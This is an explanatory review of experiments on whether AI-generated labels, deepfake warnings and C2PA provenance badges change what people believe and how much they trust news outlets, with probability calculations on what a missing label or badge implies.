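People can believe a label saying that a written argument is AI-generated and still be persuaded by the argument. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, which shifted their views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label naming either an AI model or a human expert as the author, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. In the British experiment, too, the ChatGPT notice made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in basic income without changing support for it.

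This can be rational. A good argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it, and PsyPost points out that these messages were deliberately factual and logical. A video of a confession, however, is evidence only if the person really confessed, so viewers who know it is fake should give it no weight.

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested whether a deepfake still influences people who have been warned about it. In two experiments, American participants watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty), with 0 meaning "impossible to say", and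 explained their answer. A control group saw a version in which noise from a slot machine drowned out the incriminating words.

The first experiment had 175 participants and compared only the warned group with the control group. Warned viewers gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. The second experiment had 275 participants and added a group that received no warning and a group that read only a general reminder that deepfakes exist.

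| What participants saw in the second experiment | Average guilt rating | Judged Carter guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 2.14 | 86.5% |
| Deepfake, general reminder | 0.73 | 62.5% |
| Deepfake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47.1% |
| Confession drowned out by noise | −0.29 | 10.4% |

If the specific warning had worked completely, the third row would match the fourth. On the rating scale, the warning removed (2.14 − 0.62) ÷ (2.14 + 0.29), or about 63%, of the deepfake's effect. Measured by the share of people who judged Carter guilty because of the video, it removed about 52%. These estimates are rough because each group had fewer than 50 people.

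The general reminder lowered guilt ratings without making people more likely to think the video was a deepfake. They may have become less sure of video in general, which fits the earlier experiments on general warnings. The specific warning also worked when it was untrue. It cut the share who judged Carter guilty because of the video from 90% to 66% when it was attached to genuine footage of the actor playing him.

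In the third experiment, 223 British participants watched a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat. Clark and Lewandowsky made the fake version with generative AI instead of the face-swapping software they had used earlier. Among viewers of the deepfake, 87.5% of those who received no warning believed the confession because of the video, compared with 56% of those who were warned.

Most surprisingly, among people who said they believed the video was fake, 54% and 45% in the bribery experiments still judged Carter guilty because of it, and the figure in the influencer experiment was 50%. These figures may overstate how irrational they were, because the group seems to include people who answered only "maybe yes" when asked whether the video was a deepfake. The video should have had no effect on someone certain it was fake, but someone who thought it might be real had some reason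 to give it weight.

### The continued influence effect

Psychologists call this the continued influence effect, in which information still affects people's judgement after they learn that it is false. They knew of it long before deepfakes. Clark and Lewandowsky cite, for example, research on jurors told to disregard inadmissible evidence.

One explanation is that a correction leaves a gap in a person's understanding of events. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes a case that fits this well, in which participants read about a hit-and-run crash and then a deepfake witness named a local politician as the driver. A viewer who discards the accusation still knows that someone was injured and the driver is missing, but no longer has a suspect. This is uncomfortable, so people may fall back on the only name they have. If so, naming the real driver should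 work better than a warning alone, though the researchers didn't test this.

The paper's two experiments, each much larger than Clark and Lewandowsky's, also found that a warning reduces a deepfake's influence without ending it. Even when combined with the introduction that discredited the witness, a warning only about halved the deepfake's effect on judgements of guilt. The paper isn't a fully independent check, because Clark and Lewandowsky co-wrote it and the method is similar.

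The gap explanation fits the other videos less well. Nobody had mentioned a bribe before Carter confessed to one, so discarding the confession leaves no unsolved crime. People may instead have relied more on what they saw than on the warning. In the first experiment, participants who thought the video was fake were more likely to cite something in the video, such as a visual defect (62%), than the warning (42%). In the influencer experiment, the figures were 80% and 20%. Labels may therefore persuade fewer people when a fake is better made and has fewer defects. But a preference for visual evidence can't explain why people who did conclude that the video was fake still relied on it.

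The design of the experiments may also partly explain the result. John Carter doesn't exist, so participants had to judge a fictional man using a video that was fake within the fiction. Some may have judged him as they would a film character, whose guilt doesn't depend on whether the footage is real. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested such confusion.

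### When a fact-check doesn't repair a reputation

The American and Dutch reputation experiments described in the previous section avoid some of this difficulty because they used real politicians. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, studied more than 3,000 adults over about a week in 2021. According to Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, the American deepfake made Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, appear to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. The Dutch one made Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appear to give an extreme speech against immigration. Other participants saw genuine speeches.

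Viewers largely disbelieved the fake videos, but the videos still hurt the politicians' reputations, most of all among people who had supported them, since opponents' opinions were already low. A point-by-point fact-check straight after the video reduced belief in it further but did not repair the politician's reputation. A media literacy warning beforehand had almost no effect.

These results suggest that a video can change a person's impression of a politician even if the person doesn't believe it. Viewers might still associate Pelosi with the rioters, unpleasantly, even when they know she never said the words. The fakes affected people's opinions of the speaker but not their opinions of the riot or immigration.

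The damage had largely faded by the end of the week, which is reassuring if the fake appears months before an election but much less so if it appears two days before. The damage may also last longer outside an experiment, where people can see the same clip repeatedly. Among the Americans, watching the fake twice harmed Pelosi's reputation more than watching it once, but did not make the video more believable.

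### Whether a partial reduction is worth having

Defenders of labels can reply that a small effect on each viewer adds up. In the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, the median deepfake post had 160,000 views and the average was 8 million. Based on the weakest result above, for the plain AI label in October, a label would cut believers from 50 to about 44 in every 100 viewers. If each view is a different person, the median post would have roughly 9,000 fewer believers and a post with 8 million views would have 450,000 fewer. A notice is easy to display and leaves people free to watch, so it seems well worth having.

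The average is 50 times the median because a few posts are very popular. Most of the benefit therefore comes from labelling those few posts early, because a label can't help people who have already watched and moved on. The benefit would be smaller if people paid less attention in a real feed or if some fakes were never labelled. A full account would also have to include how labels affect belief in other posts.

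About 3.6 million of 8 million viewers would still believe the post with a label. Going from 50 believers to 44 is a reduction of about 11%, so a platform could achieve as much by showing the unlabelled post to 11% fewer people, or it could do both. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest combining labels with measures such as removing or demoting posts that break a platform's rules, while Clark and Lewandowsky think regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes. These steps do more harm than a label if the platform has mistaken a real video for a fake.

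The value of a partial reduction also depends on the harm. If a fake advertisement persuades people to send money to a fraudster, each viewer who stops believing it may be one fewer victim. But a man falsely shown confessing to a bribe may lose his job whether 87% or 47% of viewers think he is guilty.

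## What AI labels do to unlabelled and truthful posts

When a platform labels some posts as AI-made, viewers may assume that unlabelled posts are authentic. They may also read "AI-generated" as "false" and reject accurate posts that carry the label. Experiments have found both side effects. They are small, but labels also reduce belief in misleading posts only slightly. In one large study, people became slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when labels were present.

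### What a missing label is worth

The implied truth effect is the rise in belief in unlabelled items when other items carry warnings. Pennycook and colleagues named it in a 2020 study in which some headlines carried fact-checkers' warnings. *Implied Authenticity Effect*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, reports that in that study's first experiment the warnings lowered belief in the marked headlines by about 3.2 points on a 100-point scale and raised belief in unmarked ones by about 1.1.

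Some of this extra belief is justified. Suppose a feed holds 1,000 posts with pictures, of which 200 are AI-made, and the platform labels 30% of the AI-made ones and none of the real ones. It then labels 60 posts, and 140 of the remaining 940 (14.9%) are AI-made. A viewer who gave every post an 80% chance of being real should give an unlabelled one about 85%. A viewer who treats the missing label as proof that the post is real goes up to 100%, and about 15 of those 20 extra points are overconfidence.

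Let b be the share of posts that are AI-made, r the share of those that get a label, and f the share of real posts that wrongly get one. Then:

P(AI-made, given no label) = b(1 − r) ÷ [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

The table shows the result when the platform never labels a real post.

| Share of AI-made posts labelled | 5% of posts AI-made | 20% AI-made | 50% AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% | 50% |
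| 30% | 3.6% | 14.9% | 41% |
| 60% | 2.1% | 9.1% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 2.4% | 9% |

When labels cover 30% of AI-generated posts, a missing label multiplies the odds that a post is real by 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4. This is slightly weaker evidence than a close look at the clip, which changed the odds by a factor of 1.6 at the DF26 error rates.

The calculation assumes that deceptive posts are as likely to get a label as harmless ones. They probably aren't, because many labels depend on posters admitting that they used AI. Suppose that 160 of the 200 AI-made posts are harmless and 40 are deceptive, and that the platform labels 60% of the harmless ones but only 10% of the deceptive ones. It then labels 100 posts and leaves 900 unlabelled. AI-made posts make up 11% of the unlabelled posts, down from 20% of the whole feed. But 36 of the 900 are deceptive, which is 4%, the same share as in the whole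 feed. In this example, a viewer could take a missing label as evidence against AI use but not as evidence against deception.

### How much viewers read into it

In April 2025, Pawelczyk and colleagues showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with authentic news photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images, and asked whether the event in each had really happened. A control group saw no labels. The other participants saw three of the six AI images labelled either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Both labels lowered belief in the posts that carried them, by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled posts rose by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth as much.

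Belief in unlabelled posts rose by only 2 points on a 100-point scale, much less than the labels justified. Half the posts were AI images and half of those were labelled, so an unlabelled post had a 67% chance of being authentic, compared with 50% for posts in general. Participants didn't know these proportions, and a belief rating isn't quite a probability, but they clearly didn't treat a missing label as proof of authenticity. Belief also rose more for authentic photographs (2.4 points) than for unlabelled AI images (1.1 points, not statistically significant), though the study was too small to establish that difference. If the difference is real, most of the extra belief went to authentic photographs.

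*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which partial labelling also made unlabelled political posts seem more authentic. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines. The results are compatible, because the margin of error in Altay and Gilardi's second experiment includes a rise of about 2% of the scale, the increase Pawelczyk and colleagues found for pictures.

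### True and false claims with labelled images

A genuine photograph can illustrate a false claim, so knowing that an image is authentic isn't enough to judge a post. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2026), Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues showed 24 posts to 1,354 people in April 2025, half in the United States and half in the European Union. Six posts paired a true claim with a human-made image, such as one of Kim Jong Un riding a roller coaster with a British diplomat. Another six paired a false claim with a human-made image, such as a photograph of litter in Hyde Park wrongly blamed on climate protesters. The other 12 had AI-made images, half with true claims and half with false ones.

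One group saw no labels, and another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image. In the third group, one in three posts was mislabelled, either because an AI image lacked the label or because a human-made image had it. Participants said whether they believed each claim. The table compares the group without labels with the other two combined. The figures are calculated from the paper's odds ratios and describe a typical participant and post.

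| Post | Believed by the group without labels | Change in the groups with labels |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI-made image | 16% | −3 points |
| False claim, human-made image | 28% | +3 points |
| True claim, AI-made image | 45% | −5 points |
| True claim, human-made image | 35% | +1 point (not significant) |

Labels significantly increased accuracy only for false claims with AI images, where taking the label to mean "false" gives the right answer. Overall sensitivity fell from a d′ of 0.47 to 0.41, a difference that was barely statistically significant. If labels had prompted people to think harder about whether posts were true, accuracy should have risen overall.

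Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI labels increased belief in false claims with human-made images. People may assume that the platform has checked everything and labelled whatever is false. Or labels may draw their attention to AI and away from older tricks such as false captions. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Labels reduce belief in false posts with AI images about as much as they increase belief in other false posts, so they reduce belief in falsehoods overall only if more than about half of false posts use AI images. AI-made content is nearly a quarter of what Full Fact checks. In a feed with 100 false posts and the same proportion, a viewer would believe about 0.75 fewer of the 25 with AI images and about 2.25 more of the other 75. These figures are an illustration rather than a forecast, because Full Fact's caseload is not a typical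 feed. Also, half the posts in the fully labelled group carried a label, which probably made missing labels more noticeable than they would be on a platform where labels are rare.

The drop in belief in true claims with AI images was the largest of the four changes, but such posts may be uncommon. The researchers couldn't find enough of them on fact-checking sites, so they took AI images from false posts and rewrote the captions to be true.

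### The penalty on accurate content

Altay and Gilardi had already found a penalty of this kind for text. In 2023 and 2024 they showed 4,976 people in the United States and Britain true and false headlines, some written by journalists and some by ChatGPT. In the first experiment the label "Generated by Artificial Intelligence" lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 for the label "False". The AI label had a similar effect whether headlines were true or false, and whether journalists or ChatGPT had written them. People who saw no labels rated ChatGPT's versions as slightly more accurate than the originals, so worse writing doesn't explain the penalty.

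The second experiment tested what readers thought the label meant. Some were told that AI had only polished a journalist's article, others that it had written a first draft from a journalist's sources, and others that it had chosen the topic and written everything. The label significantly lowered ratings when readers were told that AI had done everything, and about as much when they got no explanation. It had no significant effect when they were told that AI had polished or drafted the text. Readers who see an unexplained label therefore seem to assume that AI did everything. Public use of AI has grown a lot since then, so this assumption may have weakened.

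The penalty may also depend on seeing labelled and unlabelled items together. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb profiles, all written by people. It reports that attributing a profile to AI lowered trust only when participants thought they were seeing a mix of AI and human writing. Real feeds contain both, and labelling only some posts makes that obvious.

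Most of these studies used volunteers from online panels. Wang and colleagues' British experiment with a ChatGPT notice used a panel recruited through randomly selected addresses, so its result is a better guide to the whole population. The notice lowered the article's rating by about 0.24 points on the five-point scale among people who read nothing about AI beforehand, and by about 0.08 among those who first read that news organisations had begun using it (both figures are estimated from the average effect and the interaction in the paper). The notice did not increase general concern about misinformation, so readers seem to have marked down the article without becoming more worried about other content online.

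*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that labels lowered people's belief in true posts and their willingness to share them. In the Chinese study by Lin and Zhang, the label made false science posts more credible and correct ones less credible, according to The Debrief.

Some experiments find no penalty. In the two reported in *It Works When It Works*, labels on political images led people to believe that AI was involved, whether or not it was, but did not change how true they thought the images were. Some viewers can evidently judge whether an image is true separately from whether AI was involved. The wording of the label, the choice of images and the exact question asked could all affect how many do.

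### The dilemma for newsrooms

Research by UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, found that disclosing AI use lowers trust, whether the disclosure is voluntary or compulsory. A newspaper that says it used AI to illustrate an accurate article could therefore lose trust. Yet in a Trusting News survey cited by the school, 87% of respondents wanted to know why journalists had used AI, and 92% wanted proof that people had checked the result.

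In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested whether disclosing the use of an AI image reduces demand for a news outlet. They gave 2,870 British adults a real article about protests in California from The Conversation, a news site written by academics. The article carried either the original agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, with or without a line naming the image's source. Readers could then ask for the site's weekly newsletter.

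| Picture | Thought it was AI-made | Requested the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Real photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Real photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Neither the AI image nor the label significantly changed demand for the newsletter. The experiment was large enough to rule out average effects above roughly five to eight points, but not smaller ones. The label may have had little effect partly because few readers took it in. Almost half of those who saw the picture with a line below it crediting DALL·E said afterwards that it was not AI-generated.

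Readers who thought the picture was AI-made were about ten points less likely to want the newsletter, and they rated the site lower, even if they had seen the real photograph. Adena and colleagues conclude that this belief reduces demand, and that AI images raise demand when readers fail to recognise them. The data don't establish either claim. The researchers assigned pictures at random but not beliefs, and a reader who already disliked the article may have been quicker to suspect AI. The second claim rests on comparing people who mistook the AI image for a photograph with people who mistook the photograph for AI, so it again compares readers who thought the picture was real with readers who thought it was AI-made.

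The randomly assigned label is better evidence. Readers of the labelled AI image rated the site's quality significantly lower than readers of the credited photograph. A labelled image can also make readers suspicious of the text. One reader who noticed the label wrote, "I assume the whole article, not just the photo, is AI generated."

So disclosing AI use can hurt an outlet's reputation, and an outlet that keeps quiet avoids this unless someone finds out. Suppose that disclosing an AI image lowers trust in an outlet by 4 points and that getting caught hiding one lowers it by 20 (both invented figures). Hiding the image then loses less trust on average unless the chance of discovery is above 4 ÷ 20, or 20%. If careless outlets reason this way, labels will appear mostly on the work of honest ones, while readers still treat them as a warning. Outlets that never use AI also face suspicion, since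 more than 40% of readers took the agency's photograph for AI even when it carried a credit.

### Whether better labels would help

One proposal is to label only misleading posts. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers push for AI labels* argues that labels should reflect whether a change matters to the audience instead of just describing the technique. Altay and Gilardi recommend labelling false AI content as false, which in their experiment had more than three times the effect of an AI label. This would spare accurate posts the penalty, as long as the platform judged them correctly. But establishing that a post is misleading takes longer than establishing that AI made it, so more false posts would go unlabelled in the meantime. The implied truth effect would also remain, since Pennycook and colleagues discovered it with this kind of warning. Readers could be even more likely to misread a missing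 "false" label than a missing AI label, because they may take it to mean that the claim is true.

Another proposal is for labels to say what AI did. The evidence for this is strongest for text, where the penalty on headlines disappeared when readers learned that AI had only polished or drafted an article. Altay and Gilardi also cite a study by Toff and Simon in which listing the sources the AI had used greatly reduced the loss of trust in AI-written articles. However, Altay and Gilardi gave readers the definition before the task, questioned them on it and then repeated it. Few people scrolling through a feed would study a label that carefully. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), an experiment with 105 people, more detailed labels on AI images seemed more transparent but didn't change engagement. Detail also doesn't help an outlet whose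 label would have to say that AI invented the whole scene.

Warning users that a platform doesn't catch everything may do little to reduce their overconfidence. The implied truth effect persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, according to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 67% of the group that saw every AI image labelled said afterwards that they had noticed AI images without labels. The question may have prompted that answer, but people can evidently doubt a labelling system in general and still rely on it.

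A vague warning such as "Some AI content may not be labelled" also leaves out the share of AI-made posts that the platform catches, which viewers need in order to judge an unlabelled post. The warning is true whether that share is 30% or 90%. If a fifth of all posts are AI-made, an unlabelled post has a 15% chance of being AI-made in the first case and a 2% chance in the second. The platform may not know the share itself, because it can't easily count the fakes it has missed.

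Marking items that have passed a check may work better. Pawelczyk and colleagues recount that the implied truth effect disappeared when Pennycook and colleagues added "Verified" labels to some headlines. Readers could then see that an unmarked headline hadn't been checked, so they had less reason to assume that it had passed. For photographs and video, the nearest equivalent is a provenance badge on authentic material.

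## How provenance badges work and what viewers make of them

A provenance badge can help viewers trace a genuine photograph or clip to whoever recorded or published it. The technology gives strong evidence of who signed a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but no evidence of whether the scene was staged or the caption is true. In the largest experiment, people who saw detailed provenance records under news pictures trusted the outlets slightly more, including outlets with poor reputations. In another experiment, a notice that the record was faulty made people doubt honest posts.

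### From the camera to the badge

Suppose a broadcaster's camera operator films a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera stores statements with the clip, such as the time and place of recording. *Content Credentials* (Parnall and Halford, 2025) describes how the BBC tried a camera of this kind, made by Sony.

It then calculates a hash, a short code computed from the file. One common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, but altering one pixel in one frame gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same code. If someone later computes the hash and gets a different result, the footage has changed.

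A forger who altered the clip could also replace its hash, so the camera adds a digital signature. The camera computes this signature from the hash and the statements, using a stored secret number called the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. A certificate authority, an organisation that checks identities, vouches that the public key belongs to a particular company or product.

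In the newsroom, an editor trims and brightens the clip. This changes the hash, so the editing software creates a second signed record with the new hash, a list of the edits and a link to the first record. The broadcaster adds its own signature when it publishes the clip. *Media Provenance*, by Bevan, Earnshaw and colleagues, explains that these linked records can show a clip's whole history back to the camera.

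When a viewer opens the story, software recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the latest record, and checks that the signature is valid and comes from a signer on a trusted list. If all the checks pass, the viewer sees a badge. C2PA recommends four levels of display. The first is an icon showing that a record exists, the second summarizes the main facts, and the other two give much more detail.

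Much news footage comes from bystanders whose phones don't sign anything. In a trial on the BBC News website, the BBC's verification team checked such footage by hand, using methods such as comparing the location and weather with other sources, and then signed its findings along with the clip. According to BBC News Labs' *Embedding transparency, enhancing trust*, one story in the trial was about armed gangs storming a prison in Haiti. The signed history of a clip like this starts at the BBC, so the viewer relies on journalists' checks rather than a camera's signature.

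### What a valid badge proves

A valid badge proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed the file or its record since. Everything else in the record is a claim by the signer. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study of these technologies, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress that a validated record does not prove that the content is true.

| Question about the flood clip | What a valid badge establishes |
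|---|---|
| Did this broadcaster sign the file? | Yes, unless someone else has got hold of its private key |
| Has anyone changed the file since then? | No |
| Did someone film it at the recorded time and place? | Only that the signer claims so |
| Did anyone use AI on it? | Only what the signers recorded |
| Did someone stage the scene? | Nothing |
| Is the caption on a repost true? | Nothing directly, though the date and place may contradict it |

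The last row describes one of the most useful cases. IPTC's *What is Media Provenance?* gives the example of a ten-year-old video of electoral fraud in another country being used as proof of fraud in a current election. A viewer who opened the record would see from the signed date and place that the claim was false.

A picture with a badge may be AI-generated, because AI tools can sign their output too. The record then correctly lists AI as the source, but a viewer who sees only the icon may mistake it for a mark of authenticity.

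Signing can also protect someone whose genuine footage others call fake. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against such claims. This should reduce the liar's dividend, but only among people who accept the signature. The Iranian government supporters who dismissed the authenticated protest video would probably have dismissed a signature too.

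### Lost records and unsigned footage

The record is stored in the file, but some social media sites remove it when a user uploads a clip, and a screenshot doesn't include it. The flood clip could therefore have a complete history on the broadcaster's site and none in a social media feed.

Other genuine footage never had a record. Signing is usually optional, and guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and its American, British and Canadian counterparts lists legitimate reasons not to sign, including privacy and technical limits. The agencies advise people not to trust media less just because it lacks a record, but they expect that the public may come to suspect unsigned media if signing becomes widespread.

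Both statements are reasonable, because the meaning of a missing badge depends on how many genuine videos have one. Let b again be the share of fakes, and g the share of genuine videos that carry a valid badge. If no fake carries one, then:

P(fake, given no badge) = b ÷ [b + (1 − b)(1 − g)]

| Genuine videos with a badge | 5% of all videos fake | 20% of all videos fake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 20% |
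| 5% | 5.2% | 21% |
| 50% | 9.5% | 33% |
| 90% | 34% | 71% |

While badges are rare, a missing badge is almost no evidence that a video is fake. If 90% of genuine videos had badges, viewers would have good reason to suspect a video without one, but it might still be more likely to be genuine than fake. In a feed of 1,000 videos with 50 fakes, the videos without badges would include 95 genuine ones and at most 50 fakes.

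Those 95 would probably include a disproportionate number of clips from people who have older phones, lack reliable internet access, or are afraid to leave any trace of who or where they are. Young and colleagues mention citizens' footage of human rights abuses as a case where people may need other evidence to judge a video that has no formal record. A rule of thumb that works well on average could therefore fail for some of the most important footage.

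### Signers and displays that mislead

A signature is only as trustworthy as the signer and the device. A dishonest signer can attach a false date to a file, and the record will still pass every check. In 2025, C2PA started a certification programme that keeps a list of approved products and certificate authorities. The list has to change quickly when someone steals a key or misuses a certificate.

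Young and colleagues explain that a data centre can protect its signing software and keys well, but the owner of an ordinary computer controls every program on it, including the one that writes the provenance record. Modern phones offer better protection than ordinary computers, and the protection in cameras varies. They conclude that a conventional offline camera can't produce high-confidence records unless it has secure hardware inside. A record that AI made a picture can therefore be more secure than a record that a camera took it, which is awkward for news. Newer versions of the standard give certificates different security levels, but viewers will benefit only if the display makes the difference clear.

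An accurate record can also mislead people if a platform summarises it badly. Moruzzi, Tallyn and colleagues (2025) report in *Content Authenticities* that LinkedIn and Meta at first marked entire images as AI-generated even when someone had used AI on only a small area. A news photograph with a trivial retouch would then look fabricated. Young and colleagues warn that people could exploit such displays to discredit genuine pictures, and recommend showing where the edits are and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original.

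Platforms display credentials differently. In one set of examples, LinkedIn automatically showed the credentials of an AI-generated test image, while on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube the notice appeared after the person posting chose to add an AI label. Anyone can draw a fake badge onto a picture, so an icon is meaningful only if it is part of the site or app itself and opens a provenance record.

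### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark can help recover a lost record. The kind used here is a signal embedded in the picture or sound through changes too slight for people to notice. It can carry an identification number that points to a copy of the signed record in a database, so it can still work after a website has removed the record from the file. But software can miss a watermark or find one that isn't there, and skilled attackers can remove or forge watermarks.

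A fingerprint is a looser kind of hash, which stays the same or nearly the same when someone resizes or compresses a picture. A company can store the fingerprints of its pictures and search for matches later, without adding anything to the files. Because the hash is loose, two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and a small edit that changes a picture's meaning may leave its fingerprint unchanged. A person therefore has to check important matches.

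The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners use the name Durable Content Credentials for signed records backed by both a watermark and a fingerprint. Young and colleagues listed 60 possible combinations of results from checking a file's signed record, watermark and fingerprint, assuming the signer had created and signed the file in a secure online system. Only 20 gave high confidence. In 16 of these, the file still had a valid record with a matching hash. In the other four, the watermark led to a stored record whose hash matched the file. A fingerprint match alone never gave high confidence.

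(The 60 combinations aren't equally likely, so this doesn't mean that a third of real files would pass.)

The watermark route gives high confidence only if the stored hash matches, which requires an exact copy of the footage. Social media platforms usually compress videos on upload, which changes the hash. For a compressed copy of the flood clip, the watermark could still suggest where the clip came from, but it couldn't prove that nobody had altered it. One solution would be for the platform to check the original record on upload and then sign the compressed version as a new step in the clip's history. Young and colleagues suggest that platforms explore adding records of this kind.

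They also recommend that public checking tools consider showing only high-confidence results, and that investigators get access to the weaker signals. This would spare viewers many confusing, inconclusive results, but it would leave many genuine clips with no visible result.

Microsoft helped found C2PA and has an interest in its success, but the study still expects sophisticated attackers, such as governments and organised criminals, to be able to defeat all three technologies. It also points out that harmful content from open-source AI models won't carry these signals.

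### How badges affect trust in news outlets

Trattner, Forstner and colleagues ran the largest experiment on badges, reported in *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in News Platforms Across Western Countries*. In October and November 2024, they showed 6,114 adults in the United States, Britain and Norway news previews made up of a headline, an introductory sentence and a picture. Each participant saw three previews from a relatively trusted outlet in their own country (CBS News, BBC News or NRK) and three from a less trusted one (HuffPost, The Sun or ABC Nyheter).

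The researchers varied what appeared under the pictures. Some participants saw nothing there, and others saw only the Content Credentials logo. A third version added the source, date, place and a note about edits. The fullest version also described how the outlet had verified the picture and what edits it had made. After each set of three previews, participants rated how much they generally trusted information from that outlet. The table shows changes on seven-point scales, compared with seeing nothing under the picture.

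| Under the picture | Trust in the outlet | Credibility of its images | Clarity about the image's origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logo only | +0.13 | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Logo and source details | +0.29 | +0.54 | +1.51 |
| Full record | +0.50 | +0.77 | +2.01 |

The full record raised average trust from 3.91 without a badge to about 4.4, a modest gain equivalent to half the participants moving up one point. The badges explained about 2% of the variation between the two ratings each person gave. They made a much bigger difference to whether people felt they knew where a picture came from, which is the information the record provides.

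More detail produced more trust in all three countries, while the logo alone had no effect in the United States. This matters because most badges start as an icon that people have to open. If one viewer in ten opened the full record and the rest saw only the logo, the average gain would be about 0.17 points (0.9 × 0.13 + 0.1 × 0.50), a third of the effect of showing everyone the full record. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and people who open records may differ from those who don't. Trattner and colleagues acknowledge that their prominent display probably made the badges look more effective than they would be on a real site.

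With each added level of detail in the badge, less trusted outlets gained about 0.05 points more trust than trusted ones. That adds up to 0.16 points from no badge to the full record, while the overall gap in trust between the two kinds of outlet was roughly one point. The evidence that less trusted outlets gained more is fairly weak (p = 0.037), but there is no sign that badges raised trust only in outlets with good reputations.

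Trattner and colleagues think that badges raise trust in an outlet by making its images more credible. In their data, the link between badges and trust disappeared once they accounted for how credible people found the images. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because participants rated the images and the outlet at the same stage of the survey. A better opinion of the outlet could equally have improved their opinion of its images.

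These results don't show that badges help people tell real pictures from fake ones. The researchers deliberately left out AI-generated images, so the experiment measured trust, not discernment. With no fakes in the set, a participant could have trusted every picture more without making any mistakes about authenticity.

The researchers also made up details for the records when they couldn't find real ones, and they used the same placeholder text for the edits. This was a sensible way to keep the previews comparable. But it means that people's trust rose in response to a panel of plausible details they couldn't check, so a dishonest outlet's panel might have raised trust just as much.

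### How badges affect belief in honest and deceptive posts

An earlier experiment did include deceptive material. In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023), 595 people in the United States and Britain viewed seven images and two videos in a mock Twitter feed. They rated how much they trusted each one and whether they agreed with a claim about what it showed. They then rated the same posts again with a badge that opened a record of the item's origin and edits.

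Two of the nine items were deceptive composites of several pictures, and their records showed this. Trust in the composites fell by 0.65 and 0.75 points on a five-point scale, and agreement with the false claims about them fell by 0.82 and 0.92. These effects are large for research on labels. The records gave people specific evidence, including the original pictures.

The researchers also showed about half the participants some faulty records, marked either "incomplete", which can happen when someone edits a file in software that doesn't support C2PA, or "invalid", which indicates tampering. The table shows how agreement with the claims changed after the badges appeared. The last column shows the change in discernment, which is the change for honest posts minus the change for deceptive ones.

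| State of the record | Honest posts | Deceptive posts | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, in a feed with no faulty records | +0.02 | −0.35 | +0.37 |
| Normal, in a feed with some faulty records | +0.20 | −0.25 | +0.45 |
| Incomplete | −0.45 | −0.86 | +0.41 |
| Invalid | −1.24 | −0.57 | −0.67 |

Normal records improved discernment, mostly because people believed deceptive posts less. Records marked "invalid" worsened it because they lowered belief in an honest post more than in a deceptive one.

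The "incomplete" mark lowered belief in the honest news article but had no measurable effect on belief in the deceptive post. Belief in the article was 0.43 points lower among people who saw it with the mark than among those who saw it with a normal record. The deceptive post was a composite, and people rated it about the same with or without the mark, so the drop in belief in that post seems to come from what the record revealed about the picture rather than from the mark.

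In the same kind of comparison, an "invalid" mark lowered trust in another honest news article by 1.13 points. Some extra doubt is reasonable when a record shows signs of tampering, but participants' comments suggest that many mistook a problem with the record for a problem with the picture. One participant asked for icons that were "green for trustworthy, red for untrustworthy, grey for unsure". Still, participants rated their own understanding of the badges at 4.1 out of 5.

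Viewers can also make the opposite mistake. Moruzzi and colleagues describe research by Sherman and colleagues in which some people read too much into positive signals and trusted possible misinformation. In the study by Feng and colleagues, participants trusted normal records slightly more, by 0.08 points, when faulty ones appeared elsewhere in the feed. The contents of the normal records were the same, so they apparently looked better by comparison.

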